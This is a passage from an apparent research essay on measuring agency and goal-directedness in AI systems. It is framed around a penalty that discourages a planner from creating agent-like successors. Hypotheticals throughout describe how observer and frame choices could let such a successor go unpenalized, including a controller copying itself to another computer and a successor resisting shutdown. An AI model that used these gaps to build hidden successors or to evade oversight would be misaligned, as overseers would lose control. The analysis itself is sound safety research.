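| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
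| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The second observer finds that changing the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer, and so labels the thermometer as a decision aimed at correct readings. Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable. In general, an observer who leaves out a decision labels its effects as decisions, and one who leaves out a utility labels its causes as utilities. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, which fits the use of that word in the penalty formula.

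They advise choosing variables that the observer knows how to measure and intervene on. Each variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. This advice excludes badly constructed frames, but all three thermometer frames seem to satisfy it.

Leaving out a mechanism can be as serious as leaving out a variable. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends online content and might push users toward extreme opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. In the proposal's diagram, the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions, but the diagram did not show where the user model came from. If the designers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in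 how people react to recommendations would change its predictions and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people. Two observers could therefore accept the same diagram and disagree about whether the system is trying to influence its users.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

The number of agents the procedure finds can depend on how much detail the observer includes. Many reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In the simple version that Kenton and colleagues analyze, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility rises as its estimate gets closer to the actual reward. The procedure finds two agents in this system. If the observer leaves out the critic's workings and includes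 only the action, the state of the world and the reward, the procedure finds one. Both descriptions are accurate, but a penalty of 10 points per new agent would come to 20 points under the first and 10 under the second.

A third, plausible-looking description treats only the critic as an agent. The usual analysis would then imply that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, although for all practical purposes it is.

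Kenton, the first author, later wrote in an online discussion that a coarser choice of variables would probably still show some agency, even if it changed the number of agents, but that there were no results on this yet. The paper says, more cautiously, that coarseness may affect whether the procedure finds any agents at all. In extreme cases it can, since an observer who records only that the mouse left the middle square, and not which way it went, will see the same behavior under every setting of p and q.

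### Whether the designers count as part of the thermostat

Suppose somebody replaces the heater in the greenhouse example with a cooler. The thermostat in plan B still switches the device on whenever the air is too cold, which makes the air colder. It does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the device would cool the air, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

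The relearning controller in plan C can pass the test without its designers. On the first day it would make the same mistake as the thermostat, but after relearning from that day's readings it could begin to switch the cooler on when the air was too warm. This assumes that its learning procedure allows such a rule and that the observer leaves the cooler in place long enough, since an observer who put the heater back before nightfall would see no adaptation.

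Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. They argue that the creation process often belongs in the analysis, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

This makes sense as an account of where a thermostat's apparent purpose comes from. It works badly in a penalty, because the planner is part of the creation process of everything its plan produces. If the planner had known that the heater would cool the air, it would not have installed the timer in plan A either. All three devices therefore pass the test when the observer includes their creator. With the expected utilities from the earlier example, a penalty weight λ of 20, and an agency score of 1 for passing and 0 for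 failing, the scores are:

| Plan | Expected utility | Score, device alone | Score, device with its creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: timer | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| B: thermostat | 85 | 85 | 65 |
| C: relearning controller | 90 | 70 | 70 |

A maximizing planner installs the thermostat in the first case and the relearning controller in the second. Including the creator adds the same penalty to every plan, so it does not steer the planner away from the most agent-like device.

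Leaving the creator out causes a different problem. If the planner trained a policy to pursue a harmful goal and then froze it, the policy on its own might fail the test and add nothing to the penalty, even though it could still be very dangerous in all the situations its training covered.

### When a variable counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues, who also start from the idea that agents are systems moved by reasons, object that the procedure's result depends on whether variables are labelled as mechanism variables. An observer can often describe the same causal structure with or without them. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse observes which side the cheese is on and then moves. The observer might regard the cheese's side as something the mouse sees on each trial, or as a setting of the world to which the mouse adapts. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the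 procedure finds an agent in the version with mechanism variables and none in the version without, although the two are essentially the same model. The definition does not determine which version to use.

Kenton and colleagues have a partial answer for systems that face the same situation repeatedly, where the repetition shows which variables are mechanisms. They consider a program that chooses between several options, receives a reward and chooses again. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If the observer drops the first round's choice and reward from the diagram and merges the two rounds, the resulting diagram has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the program's policy.

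The answer seems sound for a program like this one. But the observer has to decide what counts as another round of the same situation, and a successor agent might do its damage in a single round.

Much can depend on this decision for AI agents built on language models. The model's weights are usually fixed while it works, so an observer who defines its policy as the complete rule that turns every possible text into an action would conclude that the policy never adapts. That observer could exempt nearly every successor that a planner might create with today's agent toolkits. If the policy is instead defined as the model's behavior within a particular task, it can adapt as soon as the model reads that something has changed.

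In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that come close to parts of the causal procedure, though they did not run the procedure itself. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes 7 to 15 squares wide, then reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model adapted its route to each maze even though its weights stayed the same.

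In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model picked up the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the experimenters removed the door, the model picked up the now useless key in only 17 percent of trials. Removing the door resembles the cut that Kenton and colleagues use to find terminal arrows, because it separates the key from its effects. The large drop suggests that the model picked up the key mostly as a means of reaching the goal.

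The remaining 17 percent is harder to interpret. In those mazes, 75 percent of the model's mistaken moves were toward the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71.4 percent against 75.5). Under a strict application of the causal procedure, the key might count as something the model values for its own sake. The model may instead be an imperfect optimizer that is distracted by keys, which would violate the second assumption of the correctness proof. An observer can't use the procedure to choose between these explanations.

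### Scoring without mechanism labels

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the score that compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, avoids the labeling problem by using an ordinary causal model. The observer picks the variables that might be decisions and proposes a utility function. The result is a matter of degree, while the procedure of Kenton and colleagues returns only "agent" or "not an agent". MacDermott and colleagues define it as:

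**MEG_U(π) = max_π\* E_π[ Σ_D ( log π\*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]**

Here π is the system's actual policy, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The predictor π\* can be any maximum entropy policy for the utility function U, meaning the most random policy that reaches a given level of expected utility. Such a policy adds no assumptions about the system beyond its level of competence.

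For the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With a single choice, a maximum entropy policy picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β measures competence. It therefore goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting β = ln 2 gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse. This predictor produces the mouse's score of 0.19. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, β goes to infinity and the score reaches its maximum of 0.69.

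A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score. For a penalty, the unsigned score seems better, because a system that consistently works against some outcome is also pursuing a goal.

Fitting β removes one minor influence of the observer, the choice of units for utility. If the observer fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse's log probability would be −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2, so changing the units would make the mouse look more goal-directed. Under MEG, the best value of β halves when the utilities double, and the score stays the same.

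The maximum score is the sum of ln |dom(D)| over all decisions, so it grows with the number of decisions. The agency score used in a penalty must be between 0 and 1, and the simplest way to ensure this is to divide by the maximum. The 80 percent mouse then scores 0.28 and the perfect mouse scores 1, so with λ = 10 their penalties are 2.8 and 10 points.

### The CliffWorld results

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. When it moves, wind has a 30 percent chance of carrying it one square further up than intended. It receives +10 in the goal region, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

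One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The known-utility score used the environment's actual reward. The unknown-utility score used a neural network to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy.

| Squares in goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
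| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score falls by half overall as the goal region grows, although it rises a little between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger region is easier to reach, so more policies do well and reaching it is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The unknown-utility score stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. That policy therefore also fits a narrower utility function, which rewards only those squares and on which fewer policies do well.

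With four goal squares, an observer who knew the agent's real goal would give it a score of 18.9, and one who had to search for a goal would give it 35.4, so knowing the real goal would roughly halve the penalty. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where the agent sometimes moved at random. When it did so 10 percent of the time, the policy scored 2.4 on the environment's reward and 26.1 on the best utility function the search found.

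The unknown-utility scores also depend on how good the search is. If the network could represent the real reward, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8 with a single goal square, but its scores averaged 34.3. MacDermott and colleagues note that their algorithm gives only a lower bound, because the network can settle on a suboptimal utility function. An observer with less computing power would tend to find lower-scoring utility functions and set a lower penalty.

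### Choosing what to measure

When the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG requires a set of target variables and covers every utility function over them. The choice of target variables can move the score from one extreme to the other.

Every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. The greenhouse timer would be maximally goal-directed toward its own on and off signals, and plan A would receive the full penalty. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be just as uninformative. They recommend choosing targets that exclude the system's own actions.

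At the other extreme, a system always scores zero on a variable it cannot affect, as the timer does on the weather outside. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that if a maze contains no cheese, a cheese-seeking mouse scores zero, but so does every other mouse, and zero is the highest possible score in that maze, so the score does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This seems right, and it matters for forecasts because a successor that wanted something it could not yet influence would score zero until it could, which might be after the forecast had ended.

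The more ordinary danger is that the observer measures the wrong thing. If a controller kept the greenhouse at a mediocre temperature while building up a large bank balance, it might score poorly on temperature, and an observer who did not track the money would miss its main goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness in a set of variables, and that a lack of evidence is not the same as a lack of goal-directedness. The score can also depend on whether the observer records a variable as yes or no or in many gradations.

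### How far ahead to look

A dangerous successor might have a goal that lies years in the future, well beyond anything the scoring model can predict. One of the theorems of MacDermott and colleagues helps here. Let D be the decisions, T the distant target and S a set of variables in between. If D tells the observer nothing further about T once S is known, then:

**MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)**

The proof turns any utility function over the distant target into one over the intermediate variables. Each state s receives the average utility that it leads to:

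**U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) · U_T(t)**

Suppose a mouse that is on the right tomorrow has a 90 percent chance of getting cheese next week, and a mouse on the left has a 20 percent chance. A mouse that values next week's cheese at 1 then behaves as if it valued being on the right tomorrow at 0.9 and being on the left at 0.2. Every policy has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so any maximum entropy policy for the distant goal is also one for the nearer goal. The observer therefore has at least as many predictors to choose from when measuring S, so the score cannot be lower.

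MacDermott and colleagues call these nearer aims pseudo-terminal goals, because an observer cannot tell them apart from things the agent wants for their own sake. A system that is goal-directed toward next week must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow. An observer who wanted to know whether the controller in plan C was pursuing something in March would only need to measure the state of things at the end of January, without having to predict March.

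The condition on S is demanding because its variables have to include every route by which the decisions affect the distant target. If the controller had saved a copy of itself on another computer in January, and the observer had recorded only temperatures and plants, the theorem would not apply to what the copy did in March. The observer also has to consider every utility function over S, and the CliffWorld search shows that this may fail in practice.

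The theorem holds in only one direction. A high score for January does not show that the system has a goal for March, since it might be aiming at some state in January for its own sake. A penalty based on intermediate variables would therefore sometimes penalize short-term goals that the designer considers harmless.

### Ability and inner workings

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures, including MEG and the causal definition, for mixing the two. They define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a system actually uses:

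**GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)**

In one test by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. A separate test measures how accurately the model can estimate a block's height when that is its only task. From this, the researchers simulate how tall the tower would be if the model fully used that ability. Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of the simulated height, often because they took too few measurements.

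This measure depends on what the observer believes the system can do. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16 cm and the observer thinks it could reach 17 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. An observer who thinks it could reach only 16.25 cm gives it (16 − 15)/(16.25 − 15) = 0.8. The measure is also a poor basis for a penalty, because a weak system that does its best scores 1, while a very capable system that uses half its ability scores 0.5 and may be far more dangerous.

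Another possibility is to look inside the system, which MacDermott and colleagues suggest might eventually reveal which variables its goals concern, so that the observer would not have to choose them. Arghal and colleagues made a start on this in the maze experiments by training probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The language model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, including in some respects where the map was inaccurate. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move.

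Rajcic and Søgaard had less success. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance. This is compatible with the finding of Arghal and colleagues, who looked for particular information in the activity of one network rather than comparing the raw weights of many. Networks with the same goal may have very different weights. Neither method is available to a planner that is still comparing plans, because it has no finished successor to inspect.

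### Experiments on a system that does not exist yet

Like MEG, the causal procedure requires experiments. The observer has to change the mechanisms and see how the system adapts. Before the planner has carried out its plan, the observer can do this only inside a world model.

The causal procedure may require a great many experiments, because its simplest form goes through every ordered pair of variables and every combination of values for the rest. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms. If each had only two possible values, finding the arrows alone could take 30 × 2⁴ = 480 comparisons. With 20 variables in total, it could take 380 × 2¹⁸, or about 100 million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist, but these rely on further assumptions about the system.

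Other agents in the environment make the calculation harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese and can watch each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The observer then has to model each mouse's beliefs about the other, and the computation needed to solve such games exactly can grow exponentially. A successor that dealt with people and other AI systems would present the same problem.

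A simulated successor also adapts only if the world model represents it as something that adapts. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), the arrows into an agent's decision rule reflect assumptions about how rationally agents choose. An experiment on a real mouse can prove such an assumption wrong, but a simulation can't, because the simulated mouse behaves as the model predicts. Suppose the scoring model represents plan C's controller as a fixed daily schedule of on and off signals. Replacing the heater with a cooler in the simulation will then leave the schedule unchanged, and the controller will receive an agency score of zero even though the real controller would relearn.

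## Whether any verdict could hold for every observer

Every test so far has left the observer something to choose, such as a list of goals or a set of variables. A better test might remove these choices, or the idea of an agent might require them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend the second view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments that the observer brings.

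### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Abel and colleagues define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal.

The observer draws the boundary by deciding what belongs to the agent. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, the observer can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers. This choice matters for measurement because the program's optimal policy can change with the boundary.

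An observer must also decide whether a system originates its own actions. For example, a bird originates its motion when it flaps its wings, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Telling such cases apart in general requires a causal model, and Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the verdict depends on the variables in the model.

It is too easy to attribute goals to things. A rock, for example, might have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behavior fits a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good. The observer therefore needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's question of whether attributing the goal helps predict behavior.

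Observers may disagree about whether a fixed table that assigns one action to each input is adaptive. One may call it adaptive because its output changes when the input changes, while another may call it fixed because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame too. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof of the thesis to later work.

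### Whether the choice is arbitrary

There is a good argument that observers have to choose a frame, but it does not follow that the choice is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues claim. Two frames can give different verdicts without being equally good. A thermometer in a greenhouse has to go somewhere, but if the aim is to protect the plants, a spot among them is better than one on top of the heater. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. If one of these principles held up, the choice would not be arbitrary.

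It also does not follow that agency as a whole depends on the frame just because each of the four conditions does. Suppose that a rock has a goal but does not adapt in one frame, and adapts but has no goal in another. Both conditions depend on the frame, yet the rock is not an agent in either frame. The conclusion does follow if observers may combine commitments freely, because they can then take the most lenient option every time. But then a designer learns from the thesis only that a lenient enough observer can call almost anything an agent and a strict enough one can call almost nothing an agent. Observer-relativity is a problem for a penalty when frames that people would seriously propose lead to different verdicts on a particular successor. Such frames would probably lead to the same verdict on a brick, but they lead to different verdicts on the relearning controller in the greenhouse.

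Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), go further than Abel and colleagues. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they regard agency as a status that people attribute to each other and to machines, not a property of an individual system that anyone could locate or measure. They cite a study in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others did not. They also warn that companies can deflect blame by calling their products agents.

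This seems a fair account of how people use the word "agent", but a penalty does not have to be based on whether something counts as one. Its designer wants to know whether a successor would keep working toward some outcome while people tried to stop it, and that does not depend on what they call the successor.

### Dennett's Martians

Dennett faced a version of this problem in *True Believers*. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked him to imagine Martians who understand people as completely as an engineer understands a thermostat. These Martians can track particles on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without supposing that anyone has beliefs or goals. If being an agent means being easier to predict in terms of goals, people seem to be agents only for observers with human limitations.

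Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how the broker's finger will move on the dial. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. These movements are all ways of ordering 500 shares, and Martians who think only about particles would not notice this.

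Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what they would miss. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular black bars with some stray dots, it may be shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots are wrong and about 730 bits if 25 percent are. At 50 percent they take all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and there is no longer a real pattern.

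This suggests basing the penalty on a comparison of the goal-based description with the raw record, rather than with the observer's best mechanical model. A Martian's superior knowledge of mechanics would then not lower the penalty, just as it would not lower the goal-directedness score that MacDermott and colleagues define.

But comparing a goal-based description with the raw record would also count Dennett's lectern as an agent, because "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of the lectern's positions at every moment. Dennett excluded the lectern because people already knew that it would stay put, which makes the verdict depend on the observer's knowledge again. Comparison with the raw record gives a more stable score but penalizes lecterns. Comparison with a mechanical model avoids this, but may also fail to penalize a dangerous successor because the scoring model can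 predict its behavior too well without referring to goals.

*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* questions what the Martian thought experiment proves. Suppose a human sees nothing on a rugged slope that could stop a rolling rock, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who could only simulate particles would find this as miraculous as a prediction about a stockbroker, even though the rock has no beliefs or goals. A Martian who could reason about the rock as the human does might still see no agents anywhere. The objection seems right, because the thought experiment supports the reality of large-scale patterns in general but does not show that agents are a special class among them.

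Dennett also accepts that two rival patterns in the same data can both be real. In his example, two people interpret the behavior of a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the long run, but only one expects her to kill herself. Whoever turns out to be wrong can treat the failure as noise, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. This is a problem for a penalty that exists mainly for rare and serious cases, because two scoring models with equally good records could disagree about exactly those cases.

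### Looking inside the system

Inspecting a system's internal states might settle whether it is an agent when observing its behavior cannot. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out the intended actions. An observer who watches only behavior can therefore miss that capacity.

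Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that uses internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state that changes over time. The decision maker sees only signals about this state and earns rewards that depend on the state and on its own actions. The best strategy is to assign a probability to each hidden state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every signal, and choose the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

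The observer starts with a machine whose internal workings are known, then looks for a decision problem and a map ψ that assigns a belief to each internal state m. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

- Whenever the machine receives a signal that is possible under the decision problem, the belief assigned to its new state is the one that Bayes' rule requires.
- The machine's output is always the best action given its assigned belief, or **output(m) = π\*(ψ(m))**, where π\* is the optimal policy.

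Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean the machine together with the interpretation. In their worked example, the machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

If m is 0 and the machine receives signal 1, its update rule moves m to 0.25. In the decision problem, the hidden state was certainly 2, and action 1 changes it to 1 with probability ½. Signal 1 has probability 1/5 if the new hidden state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives (½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 0.25, which matches the machine's update.

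The hidden state need not exist outside the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent but not correct, because an agent can be wrong about the world. This is reasonable, but it lets the observer invent the world the beliefs are about.

The test builds on *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). One of the paper's examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. An observer can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, or as working out which of two particular coins somebody is tossing.

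Suppose the machine has counted 7 heads and 3 tails. Under the first interpretation, if every bias was equally likely at the start, the machine's probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.67. Under the second, suppose one coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, and both were equally likely at the start. The odds in favor of the first coin are now 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the probability of heads is 0.57. Both sets of beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every toss, so an observer who inspected every part of the counter still could not tell which interpretation was correct.

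Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions, could settle the matter. A successor agent's designer is the planner, whose intentions may be no easier to establish.

The test would also miss many successors, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions, and most AI systems only approximate these. For machines with finitely many states, Virgo and colleagues find that a nontrivial interpretation can exist only if some transitions between states are impossible. If a successor had a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping from any state to any other, only trivial interpretations would remain, although its behavior would hardly change.

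### Attempts to remove the observer

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) treat beliefs more simply, as sets of possibilities without probabilities. They prove that whenever a system can keep itself or its surroundings within a desired range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently.

Two observers can assign different beliefs to the same thermostat, and both interpretations can update consistently. Suppose the greenhouse warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above. Once the temperature is cycling between 19 and 21, the thermostat is "on" only at 19 or 20 and "off" only at 20 or 21, so one observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off"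 as the belief that it is 20 or 21. If the desired range is 18 to 22, another observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 18 and 21, and "off" as the belief that it is between 19 and 22.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer assigns to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. A penalty could exclude interpretations as trivial as the doorstop's, but someone would have to decide how closely a system's beliefs must follow its surroundings before it counts as an agent.

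Virgo and colleagues identify three choices the observer makes: where the system's boundary is, what the system is trying to do, and how it does it. Unlike Abel and colleagues, they deny that interpretation is arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. They also suggest ways one might try to eliminate the observer.

One way to seek a verdict that holds for every observer is to study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving it. Whoever designs the penalty would still have to combine the resulting verdicts into one number. If a single interpretation as an agent were enough for a penalty, making a doorstop would be penalized too. Averaging the verdicts would require weights. Virgo and colleagues also mention scoring the choices numerically, which requires a standard for the scores. Another approach, from theories of life, treats self-maintenance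 as more fundamental than other goals. That may suit organisms, but a dangerous successor could have a goal that it achieves by destroying itself.

*Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes measuring agency by a system's own causal structure. It uses integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far a system's states, taken as a whole, bring about its later states. The proposal uses Φmax, the theory's measure of consciousness, to measure agency as well. If this is right, agency belongs to the system itself. But the theory is contested, and the proposal concerns the experience of having purposes and owning one's actions, which a successor could lack and still be dangerous.

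The information-processing hierarchy proposed in 2026 offers only a necessary condition for agency. A designer could use it to exempt systems that fail the condition from the penalty, but meeting the condition would not show that a system is an agent.

### What an irrational agent wants

Observers who agree that something is an agent may still disagree about its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows exactly what a system does in every situation. The observer tries to divide this behavior into a reward function and a decision procedure that turns rewards into actions. If the system might be irrational, any reward function fits any behavior, because the decision procedure could ignore the reward.

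One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would fix this. For the thermostat in the greenhouse, all of the following explanations predict the same behavior:

| What the thermostat wants | How it decides |
|---|---|
| A temperature near 20 °C | It picks the best action |
| A temperature far from 20 °C | It picks the worst action |
| Nothing | It follows its wiring |
| To follow its wiring | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

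The second explanation reverses both the goal and the decision procedure of the first, so it is only slightly longer in any reasonable programming language. The last two need only a description of the behavior and a short instruction, so they are close to the shortest explanations possible. Further observation cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they always make the same predictions.

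Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points, given a reasonable language. They also argue, without proof, that a realistic account of a human is longer than the contrived ones. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This argument may not apply to a successor with a simple goal and few biases, since a realistic account of it could be short, but the problem of the reversed goal would remain.

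If two observers attribute opposite goals to the same system, their disagreement has little effect on a penalty on agency itself. Under MacDermott and colleagues' score, for example, a mouse that avoids cheese is as goal-directed as one that seeks it. The disagreement matters more for a penalty that applies only to successors with dangerous goals. Explaining the thermostat as a device with no goals is a problem for both penalties, because it leaves no agent to penalize.

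Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that behavior alone cannot supply these assumptions. For example, the agents-and-devices test assumes that agents usually choose the best action and otherwise make random mistakes. Because people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions. Agreement between several human auditors might therefore reflect their shared assumptions and provide little independent evidence about the successor.

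### Verdicts relative to a stated frame

A verdict can be relative to an observer and still be a matter of fact. A car can be moving at 50 km/h relative to the road and 100 km/h relative to an oncoming car, and anyone can check both speeds. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor make a similar point about their interpretations. The observer chooses an interpretation, but whether it fits a particular machine has a definite answer, which experiments could in principle find.

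A designer could therefore write the frame, including the boundary, the variables, the possible goals and the amount of adaptation that counts, into the penalty before the planner starts work. Two auditors who applied this frame to the same forecast using the same method of calculation should get the same score. If they did not, one would have made a mistake that the other could find. The planner also could not pick a convenient frame for each plan.

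Speed limits also show that people can justify choosing one frame even when the facts allow others. Lawmakers measure speed relative to the road because most things a car might hit are standing still on or beside it. A penalty's designer could likewise choose a frame that counts resistance to being switched off as adaptation, because such resistance is part of what makes a successor dangerous. Designers who worried about different dangers would choose different frames, but each could give reasons.

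The comparison with speed fails when somebody wants to change frames. Anyone who knows how two cars are moving can convert a speed relative to one into a speed relative to the other, but no known rule converts the engineer's score of 0.1 for the relearning controller into the auditor's 0.9. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this analogy is flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions about what the person will do. Frames for agency look more like these interpretations than like temperature scales. An auditor who distrusts the official frame has to rerun the whole test in another, and a low score in the first may be poor evidence of a low score in the second.

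Also, stating the frame specifies only F in the penalty formula. Two auditors who share every definition can still assign different penalties to the same plan if their world models predict different successors.

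## Whose world model should set the penalty

Even with a written frame, a designer has to choose an observer to run the test. The observer could be the planner itself, a frozen reference model, the human overseers, a stronger auditing system, or a panel. Each has different information, so each misses different agents and penalizes different harmless systems.

### The candidates

Using the planner's own model takes the least extra work, because the planner already needs it to estimate expected utility. It also contains the most detail about the plan, including the code of any successor the planner intends to write. If the test compares goals with mechanisms, this detail weakens the penalty, because better mechanical knowledge tends to lower the score. The planner would probably set the penalty too low for successors it designed itself and too high for harmless equipment from an unfamiliar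 supplier. The planner's errors and incentives can also distort the scores, and outsiders would struggle to check them because the model may change whenever the planner learns something.

A frozen reference model is a world model that the designer saves on a certain date and never updates. A plan that gets a 6-point penalty under it today will get the same penalty next year, however much the planner has learned. Anyone with a copy can recompute a penalty, and the designer can test the model on familiar devices before relying on it. But a model saved before people built agents out of language models might represent such an agent as a program that only produces text, and so fail to classify it as an agent. It might also give a harmless new gadget a high penalty because it has no mechanical account of how the gadget works. When the designer replaces the model, every penalty may change at once.

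Human overseers know how the equipment usually behaves and which changes would worry them. They may miss an agent that acts very fast, runs on a computer they never look at or resembles an ordinary tool. They may also see agents where there are none. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021), expects programmers to anthropomorphize a laptop less than laypeople do, because programmers understand the mechanism. Another commenter mentions a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet is moving it. In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, the device mixture predicted the path of a triangle that turns at every wall much better than the goal mixture did, with negative log likelihoods of 20.09 and 45.55, although people might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

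Overseers can explain their scores to each other and to outsiders, but they cannot score thousands of plans a minute. The designer would therefore probably have to train a model to predict their scores, and somebody would have to check that model too.

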